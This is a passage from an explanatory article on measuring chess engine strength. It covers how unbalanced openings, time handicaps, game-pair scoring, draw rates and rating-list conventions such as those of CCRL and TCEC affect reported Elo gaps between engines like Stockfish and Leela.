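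Tests of endgame tables show how hard it is to apply a result to other conditions. *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, by Uski, reports a test at the longer time control with tables for up to seven pieces, held in 8.5 terabytes of memory. After 38,184 games, the version with tables was ahead by 4.03 ± 3.48 normalized Elo, so the interval excluded zero, unlike in the earlier test. But the tables were also larger and faster to read than in that test, the games were longer and the openings were different. The gain was not clearly larger than the earlier 2.64, since the two intervals overlap widely.

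Normalized Elo gaps also do not add up reliably when players are far apart in strength. In *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span*, Laskos played engines of very different strengths against each other. One engine was about 3,500 normalized Elo ahead of another, but the successive gaps through the engines between them added up to only about 1,440. For three engines of similar strength, the gaps did roughly add up. A dominant player's score cannot rise above 1, but the noise keeps shrinking towards zero, so the ratio of score to noise can grow almost without limit. Normalized Elo is therefore suitable for planning a test between two close versions, but not for placing a wide range of engines on one scale.

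## Can uneven starts or handicaps make the gap visible?

Fishtest starts its games from unbalanced openings because strong engines draw nearly every game from a balanced position. An uneven start makes small differences in ability more likely to affect the result. Testers can also use a handicap, giving the weaker engine more and more thinking time until the two score equally, and take the extra time as a measure of the gap.

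### The border between a draw and a win

A chess engine needs a certain advantage to force a win. From a balanced start, its opponent can make several small mistakes and still hold the draw. If the opening gives White almost exactly the advantage it needs, one small mistake by either side can decide between a win and a draw. White will win despite small mistakes if the opening gives it far more than that.

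Rao and Kupper's rating model shows how much this matters, because it already includes a threshold for winning. In the earlier example, equal players drew 95% of their games, which put the threshold at 636 rating points. The two players were 62 points apart on the model's scale. Suppose they play each opening twice, exchanging sides, and each opening gives White an advantage measured on the same scale.

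| White's advantage | Games drawn | Pairs won by stronger player | Pairs tied | Pairs lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 7% | 90% | 3% | 6 |
| 636 points | 50% | 35% | 48% | 17% | 31 |
| 1,272 points | 3% | 3% | 95% | 2% | 3 |

At the border, the Elo gap is five times as large as from a balanced start, and showing which system is stronger takes about a fifth as many games. If White's advantage is twice as large, White wins nearly every game, so almost every pair ends 1–1. Laskos recommended openings like those in the middle row, which lead to draws about half the time, in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*.

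Each engine plays the good side of an unbalanced opening once, so the advantage cancels out and the result depends on what each engine does with it. Another poster in that thread objected that testers who unbalance the opening are "just confirming your input". That would be true if only one engine got the good side. The second game is rarely a copy of the first. *Season 14 superfinal statistics* (2019), which covers a 100-game match between the engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, reports that 70% of the pairs of games diverged after at most one move.

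Laskos tested the idea with early endgame positions, which strong engines usually draw even in fast games. A development version of Stockfish played Stockfish 8 for 3,000 games from balanced positions and 3,000 from unbalanced ones. It won 74, lost 51 and drew 2,875 of the balanced games, and won 734, lost 634 and drew 1,632 of the unbalanced ones. Laskos estimated that unbalanced positions would need about a seventh as many games to tell the engines apart, but part of that reduction came from counting the unbalanced games in pairs and the balanced ones singly. Counting both sets in pairs gives an estimate of about a quarter. A second experiment, against Stockfish 7, suggested a fiftyfold reduction, but its balanced match had only eight wins and four losses, too few for a reliable comparison.

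In *Anti Draw Openings*, Pohl ran a larger set of tests using whole games, matching Stockfish 15 against KomodoDragon 3.1 at three minutes per side plus one second per move. Each collection of openings provided 500 positions, which the engines played from both sides. The table combines the results for four balanced collections, then for four collections at each of three levels of advantage for White. All the unbalanced positions came from human games.

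| Openings | Draw rate | Stockfish's Elo gap | Win-to-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89% | 29 | 6.3 |
| Unbalanced, lowest level | 56% | 93 | 4.0 |
| Unbalanced, middle level | 49% | 98 | 3.3 |
| Unbalanced, highest level | 43% | 91 | 2.6 |

The Elo gap more than triples with unbalanced openings. It is largest when about half the games end in draws, as the model predicts, but the differences between the three levels could be due to chance. The win-to-loss ratio falls throughout, because the weaker engine also wins more games when it has the favored side. So testers can compare ratios from balanced and unbalanced openings only if they count pairs of games instead of single games.

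Pohl also reports a test by Andreas Strangmüller in which the difference in computing power was known. Stockfish 13 running on 32 processor threads played a copy of itself running on 16. From ordinary openings, the faster copy won 67 games, lost 10 and drew 923, an Elo gap of 20. From unbalanced positions with the kings in opposite corners, it won 333, lost 150 and drew 517, a gap of 64. The difference in computing power was the same in both matches, so the openings caused the threefold increase in the Elo gap.

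### From 81 draws to 36

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) has used uneven openings for years. Each season ends with a 100-game final, in which both engines play each side of 50 openings set by TCEC. According to TCEC's guide to its openings, closely matched programs would draw nearly 90% of their long games without uneven openings. If 95 games in a final were drawn, the champion might win by three games to two, and luck could easily decide the title.

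Chessdom lists the results of every final that Stockfish has won. The table shows some of them.

| Season | Runner-up | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 19 (2020) | Leela Chess Zero | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| 22 (2022) | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 |
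| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

*TCEC14* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) reports that the openings expert Jeroen Noomen aimed for at least 20% decisive games in Season 14. In the match, 19% were decisive. Stockfish's one-game lead corresponded to about 3 Elo points, with a standard error of 15, so it was almost no evidence that Stockfish was stronger.

Later openings were much closer to the border between a win and a draw. In Season 26, 43 of the 50 openings had a Stockfish evaluation between +0.82 and +1.01 (Noomen, 2024, *TCEC 27 superfinal book*). For Season 28, Noomen mostly chose openings with evaluations between 0.90 and 1.10, which he described as "on the edge of a win and a draw" (Noomen, 2025, *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book*). Stockfish's developers scale its evaluations so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against itself in games of about a minute per side.

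Between Seasons 14 and 29, the engines and their computers also changed, and the time bonus for each move fell from 15 seconds to 12. In Season 14, conventional engines ran on a 44-core server, and Leela used a separate machine with two graphics cards. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* ranks the hardware TCEC had by Season 28 far above any other publicly available setup. Stronger engines and faster computers normally produce more draws, so they are unlikely to explain the fall from 81 draws to 36.

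The opponent also changed, from Leela to Reckless, and a weaker opponent would draw fewer games. But Leela was still the opponent in Season 28, when only 43 games were drawn. Leela lost that match by 15 games, not much less than Reckless's 18-game loss a season later. It is also unclear whether Reckless was weaker. Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in that season's Premier Division, although over few games. The openings are therefore the most likely main cause of the fall in draws, and Pohl's tests show that they can have an effect of about that size.

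In the Season 19 final, the openings varied while the engines and hardware stayed the same. The score was still level at game 51. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* attributes Stockfish's later lead to more unbalanced openings, from which Leela converted good positions into wins less often than Stockfish did. This is a plausible explanation of one match, but a nine-game lead can also grow unevenly by chance.

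Fewer draws do not guarantee a wider margin. Stockfish's largest winning margin in a 100-game final was 20 games, in Season 12, when 62 games were drawn. In Season 25, only 50 games were drawn, but it won by just four. Unbalanced openings help reveal a difference between two engines, but they produce no margin if both engines use the favored side equally well.

### Version 17 against version 14

Stockfish's developers have published a much larger comparison between versions 17 and 14 of the engine. Each match had 35,840 game pairs. The fast games used the time limit of Fishtest's short tests, about ten seconds per side, and the slower games used that of its long tests, about a minute per side. The table shows the four matches in which both versions had equal time. The pair scores are version 17's.

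| Speed and openings | 2–0 | 1½–½ | 1–1 | ½–1½ | 0–2 | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, unbalanced | 3,291 | 25,598 | 6,509 | 432 | 10 | 165 |
| Fast, balanced | 3,139 | 16,012 | 16,073 | 610 | 6 | 108 |
| Slower, unbalanced | 1,316 | 29,060 | 5,269 | 194 | 1 | 164 |
| Slower, balanced | 1,196 | 12,279 | 22,234 | 131 | 0 | 72 |

In the slower games, version 17 won 85% of the pairs from unbalanced openings but only 38% from balanced ones. Its Elo lead was 164 points with the unbalanced openings and 72 with the balanced ones. By normalized Elo, which accounts for noise, detecting the difference takes about an eighth as many games with unbalanced openings as with balanced ones. In the fast games, where draws are less common, it takes about a third as many.

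The developers also calculate a measure that depends less on the openings. It leaves out tied pairs and compares the pairs that each side won, counting a 2–0 result twice:

game-pair measure = 100 × log₁₀[(2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½)].

For the slower games from unbalanced openings, the numerator is 2 × 1,316 + 29,060 = 31,692 and the denominator is 2 × 1 + 194 = 196. The ratio is about 162, its logarithm is 2.21, and the measure is 221. For balanced openings, the ratio is 14,671 to 131, or about 112, so the measure is 205. The Elo gap is more than twice as large with unbalanced openings, but the game-pair measure is only 8% larger.

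Rao and Kupper's model explains why the measure changes so little. Suppose version 17 wins with the good side with probability *p*, version 14 does so with probability *q*, and nobody wins with the bad side. Version 17 then wins the pair if it wins its good game and draws the other, which has probability p(1 − q). Version 14 wins the pair with probability q(1 − p). The ratio between them is

[p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)].

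In the model, a more uneven opening multiplies p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q) by the same factor, so the factor cancels out. Counting 2–0 results twice makes the cancellation exact even when the bad side sometimes wins. For the two players who are 62 points apart, the game-pair measure is 31 at all three levels of advantage, although their Elo gaps at those levels are 6, 31 and 3. If the model is correct and the two games of a pair are otherwise independent, the measure is always half the Rao-Kupper gap.

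Whether version 17's lead shrinks, stays the same or grows with more time depends on how one measures it. When both versions get six times as much time, the Elo gap falls from 108 to 72 with balanced openings but stays almost the same with unbalanced ones. The game-pair measure rises from 155 to 205 with balanced openings and from 185 to 221 with unbalanced ones.

Like the win-to-loss ratio, the game-pair measure may depend on very few results. In the slower games, version 17 lost only 131 of 35,840 balanced pairs, which gives the 205 a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. A match of 1,000 such pairs would include only three or four losses. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points*, Stockfish lost nine games in that final but no pairs, so its game-pair measure for the match is infinite.

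### How much extra time closes the gap?

The developers also gave version 14 four, six and eight times as much time as version 17. In the table, a positive number means version 17 was still ahead.

| Version 17's speed | Version 14's time | Elo gap, unbalanced | Elo gap, balanced | Game-pair measure, unbalanced | Game-pair measure, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 times | 42 | 11 | 40 | 23 |
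| Fast | 6 times | 7 | −5 | 7 | −11 |
| Fast | 8 times | −18 | −15 | −17 | −38 |
| Slower | 4 times | 88 | 19 | 98 | 100 |
| Slower | 6 times | 63 | 12 | 69 | 68 |
| Slower | 8 times | 46 | 7 | 50 | 48 |

In the fast games, version 14 needed about six times as much time to match its opponent, as the developers say. Interpolating between the rows gives a factor of about 6.5 with unbalanced openings and 5.3 with balanced ones.

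For the slower games, the developers say version 14 needs 16 times as much time to draw level with version 17. Their published matches stop at eight times, with version 17 still ahead, so the 16 is an extrapolation. With unbalanced openings, raising version 14's time from four times to eight times lowered the game-pair measure by 48 points. If another doubling had the same effect, it would remove almost all of the remaining 50 points, and version 14 would draw level at slightly more than 16 times. The same calculation for balanced openings gives about 15.

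The true factor could be quite different. Extrapolating the ordinary Elo gaps from balanced openings gives only about 12. But each doubling of time seems to help version 14 less as the total grows. With unbalanced openings, the first two doublings lowered the game-pair measure by an average of 61 points each, and the third lowered it by 48. If later doublings lower it by even less, version 14 will need more than 16 times as long. A match at 16 times would show whether that is enough, but version 14 would need 16 minutes per game plus almost ten seconds per move.

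The time ratio at which two engines score equally does not require a rating scale. At that ratio, the gap is zero under Elo and under any other model that treats the players alike, so nobody has to decide how many points a draw between strong players is worth. Chess players used handicaps this way before they had ratings. According to *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, people in the mid-nineteenth century described a player's strength by the pieces or pawns that a master could give up and still play on equal terms. The number of Elo points a pawn is worth varies with the level of play, but the handicap can be stated without converting it to Elo.

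However, the ratio does not show how many points the stronger engine will score at equal time, and it mixes the difference between the engines with the value of extra time. With unbalanced openings, the ratio rose from about 6.5 (2.7 doublings) in the fast games to perhaps 16 (4 doublings) in the slower ones. The game-pair measure at equal time rose by only 19%. The rest of the increase arose because each doubling of time had less effect in the slower games. A large ratio can therefore mean that one engine is much better, that extra time hardly helps the weaker one, or both.

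Extra time can't close some differences. An engine that always misjudges a certain kind of position may keep misjudging it however long it thinks. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player who gets a second per move and one who gets an hour will tie every game, so every time ratio appears to be the right one. Chess from balanced openings has a milder form of this problem. With eight times as much time in the slower games, version 14 was only 7 Elo points behind, which could easily look like equality in a short match. With unbalanced openings, it was 46 points behind, which made it much easier to see that the handicap was still too small.

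Testers can also use time to create an imbalance instead of measuring one. In Laskos's endgame experiment, White got four times as much time as Black, and the engines switched sides after each game. This lowered the draw rate only from 95.8% to 94.3%, while unbalanced positions lowered it to 54.4%. Laskos also tried 16 times as much time and saw no large effect. A poster called Pio suggested that if the side with less time wins, its opponent has probably made a strategic mistake that developers could study and correct.

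### Is it the same skill?

Uneven positions may reward different abilities from balanced ones. H. G. Muller argued in the thread with Laskos that a very strong engine loses from a balanced start only after a gross blunder, but that even a small inaccuracy can decide the game when the position is near the border between a draw and a win. An engine that nearly always finds slightly better moves but blunders badly once in 10,000 moves might therefore do well from uneven positions and poorly from balanced ones.

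Laskos replied that engines with larger average errors also seemed to make big errors more often, and that any game won from a balanced start has to pass through an unbalanced position. He admitted he had little data on the first point. Muller added that the data came from engines that were not extremely strong, and that the frequency of rare blunders might follow a different pattern in the strongest engines.

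Muller nevertheless preferred unbalanced positions. He argued that balanced games either measure the same skill much less efficiently or measure how rarely an engine blunders, which he thought mattered less to most users than the quality of its typical moves. This is reasonable for people who use engines to analyse games, but less convincing for correspondence players, who start from the normal position and may need to avoid just one serious mistake in a whole championship.

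Stockfish's developers have some evidence that the two skills are closely related. They ran tournaments among Stockfish versions 7 to 15 with three collections of openings, at five seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move. The nine versions finished in the same order with each collection. The gap between the oldest and newest was 628 Elo points with unbalanced openings, and 661 and 555 with the other two collections. Unbalanced openings did not produce the widest gap at this speed, presumably because the other openings also led to plenty of decisive games. But these were all versions of one engine, and the ranking of engines with different strengths and weaknesses might depend on the openings used.

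When two players are nearly level, the choice of openings can change which one wins. In the fast games where version 14 had six times as much time as version 17, version 17 won from unbalanced openings and lost from balanced ones. With 35,840 game pairs in each match, the difference was much too large to be chance. The developers describe the game-pair measure as "nearly book independent", where a book is a collection of openings. This description fits the slower games with unequal time, where the results from the two kinds of openings differ by at most about 2 points, but in the fast games they differ by 17 to 30 points.

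The choice of starting position can also hide a difference. Laskos matched a development version of Stockfish against Stockfish 7, which was about 120 Elo points weaker in normal games. From balanced endgames, the newer version won eight games, lost four and drew 988. Laskos thought these endgames were too easy for both engines. Sven Schüle replied that the two versions might be more alike in endgames than in other parts of the game. When Laskos ran tests from unbalanced endgames, the newer version won 284 games and lost 194, which supports Laskos's explanation.

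### Can developers tune engines to uneven openings?

If developers test every change from unbalanced positions, their engines may become specialists in them. Laskos himself warned that engines "might forget to play regular balanced openings". He expected strength in balanced and unbalanced positions to be related for the time being, but thought that this could change once developers tested systematically from unbalanced ones.

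Tournaments between Stockfish versions suggest that developers may have tuned the engine to unbalanced openings. From version 7 to version 12, it gained 406 Elo points with unbalanced openings and 458 with noob, the balanced collection also used in the match between versions 17 and 14. From version 14 to version 15, it gained 74 points with unbalanced openings and only 50 with noob. Tuning could produce this pattern, but so could the rising draw rate, which shrinks Elo gaps from balanced positions as engines improve. The match between versions 17 and 14 avoids most of that problem because the game-pair measure is less sensitive to draws. In that match, version 17's lead is larger from unbalanced openings than from balanced ones in the fast games, but not in the slower games with unequal time. Any benefit from tuning therefore seems modest and mostly limited to fast play.

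Organisers can make tuning harder by changing the starting positions. TCEC uses a new set of openings for each final and does not reuse it. For Season 28, Noomen took lines from the games of famous grandmasters and from Pohl's collection, and included two that favoured Black. New openings prevent developers from preparing for particular positions, but they can still train an engine for positions in which one side has an advantage of about +1.00.

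### When both engines win their good side

A pair of decisive games still ends in a tie if each engine wins once. In *UHO Draw Death?* (2022), Kappe warned that such ties were becoming common with Pohl's unbalanced human openings (UHO). In an online blitz event, Stockfish beat the engine Seer from a Catalan opening, then lost to it from the same position after they switched sides. Kappe also saw quite a few games that were effectively over two or three moves after the opening, and thought choosing suitable positions would become harder as engines improved.

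TCEC finals now include many such pairs. *Season 26 superfinal games 71-80* (2024) reports that all five pairs in those games were tied, three with two draws and two with two wins for White. For the whole Season 28 final, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela won five pairs and that Stockfish won one pair 2–0 after Leela lost a drawn position on time. Given Stockfish's final score of 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses, it must have won 19 pairs in all. That leaves 26 tied pairs, of which 16 consisted of two decisive games and 10 of two draws.

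Stockfish's lead is larger when counted in pairs. It won 36 games to Leela's 21, a ratio of 1.7, but 19 pairs to Leela's 5. With the 2–0 result counted twice, the pair ratio is 4 and the game-pair measure is 60. The 16 pairs in which each engine won one game provided no more evidence about which engine was stronger than drawn games would have.

Even with ideal openings, some pairs will be traded, meaning that each side wins one game. At the border in Rao and Kupper's model, about half of tied pairs are traded and the other half are two draws. Stockfish's developers found nearly the same balance when they matched versions of the engine against copies of themselves with a 20% time handicap. Traded pairs were 1.06 times as common as two draws for version 17 and 0.69 times as common for version 7. If traded pairs become much more common than two draws, the openings are too uneven, and testers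 can choose less uneven ones. Pohl recommends checking that 45% to 60% of games end in draws and moving to a higher or lower level of advantage if they do not.

This adjustment gets harder as engines approach perfect play. Two perfect players would tie every pair of games from any opening, however uneven. For nearly perfect engines, only positions very near the border would produce different results, so testers would need to locate that border precisely.

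### Hardware and speed

The border also shifts with the hardware and engine. Until Season 25, Noomen judged openings on his own computer, but in that season's final about half the lines were much better or worse for White than he had expected. For the next season, he had a collaborator analyse the candidates on much faster hardware, but he still warned that evaluations could change with the engine version and thinking time. Pohl had to relabel openings because a newer version of KomodoDragon rated White's advantage about 0.20 higher, so positions in the new range of 1.10 to 1.19 gave much the same results as those formerly labelled 0.90 to 0.99.

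Handicaps are at least as sensitive. Stockfish running on eight processor threads beat a single-threaded copy by 327 Elo points in fast games but by only 179 in slower ones. Multiplying the threads by eight also helped less than multiplying the time by eight. A copy with eight threads and ten seconds per game won 348 games, drew 2,104 and lost 995 against a single-threaded copy with 80 seconds, although both could use the same total processor time. A handicap of "eight times the computing power" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says which resource was multiplied.

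An accidental handicap affected the Season 29 final, which TCEC restarted because Reckless was running too slowly. In the thread *TCEC S29 division P started* (Matovic, 2026), Uski reported that Stockfish had led by five pairs to none after seven pairs with the slow version, and by two to none after the restart. Seven pairs are too few to measure the effect, and Uri Blass pointed out that the early lead might have been luck. The restart was necessary either way, because without it the result would have reflected the faulty program file as well as the engine.

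Testers can deal with this by fixing the conditions and stating them with the result. For versions 17 and 14, they would report a time ratio of 5.3 to 6.5, depending on the openings, when version 17 has ten seconds per game, and an extrapolated ratio of about 16 when it has a minute. They can't use either figure to predict the ratio at TCEC's speed, where each side gets two hours.

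## Why do engine ratings shrink, swell and disagree?

CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess engines, publishes several rating lists. In January 2026, Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on one and about 3600 on another. Both ratings can be correct, because the size of a rating gap depends on much more than the engines. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, concluded instead that at least one had to be wrong.

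*Rating compression* shrinks Elo gaps when engines draw more of their games. Diminishing returns, by contrast, are a real change in ability, because an engine that already searches deeply improves less when its time is doubled. Equally strong engines can have different ratings in separate pools if no games connect the pools. Testing an engine against closely related engines can exaggerate a gap, since the two sides differ in little besides the change being tested.

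### One move deeper

Stockfish's developers measured the gain from searching one ply (a single move by one side) deeper. Searching to depth 8 instead of 7 was worth 191 Elo points, but searching to depth 18 instead of 17 was worth only 52. The gain in normalized Elo also fell, from 263 to 105. The margins of error imply about 2,000 games per match.

The fall in normalized Elo is not enough to prove diminishing returns, because more draws also lower normalized Elo if the win-to-loss ratio stays the same. But if we treat the games as independent, we can calculate the win, draw and loss rates from the two Elo figures. At depth 8 the deeper side won about 59% of games, drew 31% and lost 9%. At depth 18 it won about 20%, drew 74% and lost 6%. The win-to-loss ratio fell from 6.4 to 3.6.

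If the ratio had stayed at 6.4, the extra draws would have cut the Elo gain from 191 to 67 and the normalized gain from 263 to 139. The actual gains were 52 and 105. The extra draws therefore explain most but not all of the fall in the Elo gain. The table converts the same results to the scales of the two rating models that include ties.

| Scale | Depth 8 against 7 | Depth 18 against 17 | Fall |
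|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 191 | 52 | 73% |
| Normalized Elo | 263 | 105 | 60% |
| Rao-Kupper | 230 | 127 | 45% |
| Davidson | 321 | 225 | 30% |

The gain shrinks on every scale, so the diminishing returns are real, but their size depends heavily on the scale. The last two rows are approximate because two games from the same opening are not fully independent.

The decline also looks steeper because it is measured from the step from depth 7 to 8, which has the largest Elo gain in the data. Some earlier steps gained much less, such as 92 points from depth 2 to 3.

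Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* includes an objection to this kind of test. One extra ply is a 20% increase at depth 5 but only 10% at depth 10, so a fair test would compare a match between depths 6 and 5 with one between depths 12 and 10. Returns still diminish by that standard. Going from depth 8 to 9 gained 186 Elo points, while the proportional increase from 16 to 18 gained about 110, with 58 from the first ply and 52 from the second.

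Each extra ply multiplies the work instead of adding a fixed amount, which also weakens the objection. Ed Schröder estimated that his engine ProDeo took about twice as long to search one ply deeper. If so, going from 5 plies to 6 requires the same proportional increase in computing as going from 17 to 18.

Tests with extra time, like the Komodo matches described earlier, show a similar decline. rebel13.nl reports that Stockfish 9 gained 109 points when its time for every 40 moves was doubled from 15 to 30 seconds, but only 45 points when it was doubled from 20 to 40 minutes. Draws rose from 55% to 67%, and the win-to-loss ratio fell from about 5 to 2.3. The slowest match had only 100 games, so the 45-point gain has a margin of error of about 40 points.

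More time doesn't always shrink the gap between two different engines. Stockfish's developers played 40,000 games between each pair of successive versions from 7 to 10, at about ten seconds per side and again at a minute. With more time, version 8's lead over version 7 grew from 96 to 100 points and version 9's lead over version 8 grew from 58 to 69. Only version 10's lead over version 9 shrank, from 71 to 66. A newer version may make better use of extra time, which can outweigh the effect of more draws.

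### What is 20% more time worth?

Stockfish's developers have published two sets of results that seem to conflict on how much the engine gains from 20% more time. In one, the gain falls from 38 points for version 7 to about 25 for version 15. In the other, it stays near 30 from version 5 to version 17.1.

The first set comes from the tournaments described earlier, in which versions 7 to 15 played from three collections of openings. The Stockfish project calls these UHO (unbalanced), noob (balanced) and 8moves. Each version entered twice, once with normal time and once with 20% more, and the gain is the difference between its two ratings. In the second set, each version played a direct match against a copy of itself.

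| Version | Tournament, UHO | Tournament, noob | Tournament, 8moves | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38 | 38 | 33 | 33 |
| 9 | 39 | 41 | 37 | 34 |
| 11 | 41 | 43 | 43 | 34 |
| 12 | 38 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| 13 | 28 | 32 | 25 | 29 |
| 15 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 32 |
| 17.1 | – | – | – | 29 |

Most of these figures have margins of error of 4 to 9 points, so the differences within a row mean little, but the trends are clearer. In the tournaments, the gain stayed near 40 points with the first two collections until version 11, then dropped around version 12, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. In the direct matches, the average gain was 34 points for versions 7 to 11 and 30 for versions 13 to 15, a small drop that could be due to chance.

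Draws cannot have compressed the gains in the direct matches much, because every version drew between 46% and 53% of its games. A rising draw rate may have compressed the gains in the tournaments, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the gains fell as much with the unbalanced openings, which are supposed to limit draws, as with noob's balanced ones.

The opponents differed too. In the tournaments, only one of the 17 opponents that a version with extra time faced was its own copy, and some of the others were more than 600 points away. The tournaments therefore measured how much extra time helps against a mixed field, while the matches measured how much it helps against an equal. A match between copies under the tournament conditions would show whether the opponents caused the difference.

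The direct matches also show that stronger engines do not necessarily gain less from extra time. Version 17.1 is hundreds of points stronger than version 7, but both gained about the same from 20% more time.

### Testing an engine against its relatives

An engine and its copy evaluate positions in the same way and make the same errors. If one of them searches a little further, it may find exactly what the other has missed. A different engine may have other weaknesses that the extra search doesn't help to exploit.

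Pohl (2025) gave the engine Torch 30% more time in games of about three minutes per side, and it gained 20 points against 15 other engines. In the Komodo experiment, doubling the time from 160 to 320 seconds gained 93 points against a copy, which suggests about 35 for a 30% increase. The smaller gain against other engines is consistent with self-play exaggerating rating differences, but Torch is also a newer and stronger engine, and Pohl used different openings.

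Ratings of successive Stockfish versions show a smaller discrepancy. In the developers' own matches, the gains from version 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9 add up to 154 points in fast games and 169 in slower ones. On the CCRL list that rebel13.nl used in 2018, where Stockfish played many other engines, version 9 was 131 points ahead of version 7. CCRL's rating program also compressed rating gaps at that time, so self-play may account for only part of the difference.

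In De Billoëz's thread, John Kominek reported a much larger distortion. He first rated engines in a large tournament where each could examine up to about 260,000 positions per move. Beyond that limit, each Stockfish version played only against itself, with one side allowed to examine more positions than the other. He added up the rating gaps, up to a budget of about 537 million positions per move.

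On this scale, versions 10 and 11 climbed above 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. The older versions rated higher because they had become much better at beating weaker copies of themselves, not because they were stronger than the newer ones. Version 10 finished above version 11 with what Kominek called a "phony-rating", but when the two played each other with the full budget, version 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50.

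Kominek's explanation was that the newer versions could draw from some of the starting positions against any opponent. If the weaker side can always draw half the games, the stronger side cannot score more than 75%, so the Elo gap cannot exceed 191 points. The versions without neural networks had no such limit, so the gaps between them kept adding up.

The same problem can arise between unrelated engines if their ratings are far apart. CCRL (2026) rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 and Crafty 25.3, a much older engine, at 2973. That 819-point gap predicts a score of 0.9% for Crafty, or about one draw in 56 games. But Peter Berger, posting in the same thread as Kominek, reported that Crafty nearly always drew a game within about ten games of slow chess from the normal starting position. One draw in ten games would correspond to a gap of only 512 points.

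Berger's games do not refute the rating. They were informal, and slow games like his produce more draws than CCRL's blitz games. Few games test such a gap directly. Under the testing conditions for CCRL's slower list, testers are supposed to avoid pairing engines more than about 400 points apart. A gap of 819 points is therefore mostly inferred from results against chains of intermediate opponents.

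### One engine, four ratings

CCRL runs separate lists for different speeds and starting positions. Besides ordinary blitz, it has a list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns identically for both sides. Double Fischer random shuffles each side's pieces independently. Chess324 does too, but it keeps the kings and rooks on their usual squares, which gives 324 starting positions.

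The table compares Stockfish 17.1 with KomodoDragon 3.3 on these lists. The blitz ratings are from May 2026, and the others are from *The latest CCRL update (29th November 2025)* (Banks, 2025).

| List | Time per side | Stockfish 17.1 | KomodoDragon 3.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 2 minutes + 1 second per move | 3792 | 3763 | 29 |
| Fischer random | 2 minutes per 40 moves | 4080 | 3992 | 88 |
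| Chess324 | 1 minute + 0.6 seconds per move | 3845 | 3736 | 109 |
| Double Fischer random | 30 seconds + 0.3 seconds per move | 3797 | 3669 | 128 |

Each list has its own anchor, so only the gaps can be compared across rows. The gaps range from 29 to 128 points. Speed, starting positions, hardware and opponents all differ between the lists. On the blitz list, for example, both engines used eight processors, which makes them stronger and their games more likely to end in draws.

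Only 40 points separate the first ten engines on CCRL's blitz list. These engines drew between 75% and 90% of their games, compared with 46% for the list as a whole. Stockfish is 7 points ahead of Torch, and their ratings have margins of error of 10 and 14 points respectively.

Stockfish's rating of about 3600 comes from CCRL's slower list, which gives each side 15 minutes for 40 moves. In July 2018, rebel13.nl compared how five leading engines fared on the blitz and slow lists, which then allowed 4 minutes and 40 minutes for 40 moves, respectively.

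| Engine | Blitz rating | Slow rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | 3491 | 3381 | 110 |
| Houdini 6 | 3456 | 3344 | 112 |
| Komodo 11 | 3429 | 3335 | 94 |
| Fire 7 | 3346 | 3261 | 85 |
| Shredder 13 | 3271 | 3201 | 70 |

The blitz and slow lists ranked the engines in the same order, but the gap between Stockfish and Shredder shrank from 220 points in blitz to 180 in slow games. Among engines rated above 3300, the draw rate rose from 65% in blitz to 75% in slow games.

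### How CCRL sets its scale

Each CCRL list needs a standard for computer speed as well as a rating scale. Testers adjust the thinking time to match an Intel i7-4770K processor, using Stockfish 10 as the benchmark, so engines get more time on slower computers (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). In CCRL's early years, the benchmark was a timed run of Crafty. The standard run took 48 seconds, so a tester whose computer took 55 gave each side 46 minutes instead of 40.

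This keeps the amount of computing roughly constant within a list. But the blitz and slow lists have no games in common, so a rating of 3600 on one may not mean the same as 3600 on the other.

CCRL also rescaled all its lists in January 2024. Its rating program, BayesElo, uses Rao and Kupper's model. Until then, CCRL had kept the program's old default threshold of 97 rating points, which implies that equal engines draw 27% of their games. In *CCRL question re bayeselo* (Modern Times, 2024), a CCRL tester reported that the real figure on the slow list was 49.6%. Another tester, Gabor Szots, let BayesElo estimate the threshold from the games and got 194 points, which implies 51%.

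Setting the threshold too low compressed the ratings, because Rao and Kupper's model could then fit the many draws only by placing the engines closer together. In this model, the probability of a draw is proportional to the probability that one side wins multiplied by the probability that the other does, so one draw is the same evidence about the gap as one win plus one loss.

The correction spread the ratings out, although none of the engines had changed. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, noticed that many engines in the middle and lower parts of the list had dropped by about 120 points, while Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50. The expected rating of Vanthoor's own engine fell from about 2170 to 2050.

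The rescaling did not remove all the distortion. The Komodo developer Larry Kaufman expected the list to remain compressed at the top and stretched at the bottom compared with ordinary Elo. The model still uses the same threshold for every engine, even though strong engines draw more often than weak ones. Michel Van den Bergh called this "fundamentally wrong" for engines of widely different strength.

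### Inflated, or more sensitive?

Some chess programmers consider the higher ratings inflated. Pohl replied to De Billoëz that computer ratings always inflate, at slow speeds as well as fast ones. He cited the Swedish SSDF list, whose organisers had to lower its ratings repeatedly. According to a history Kominek quoted, they lowered the ratings six times between 1985 and 1989 and again in 2000, by about 280 points in total, to keep computer ratings in line with human ones.

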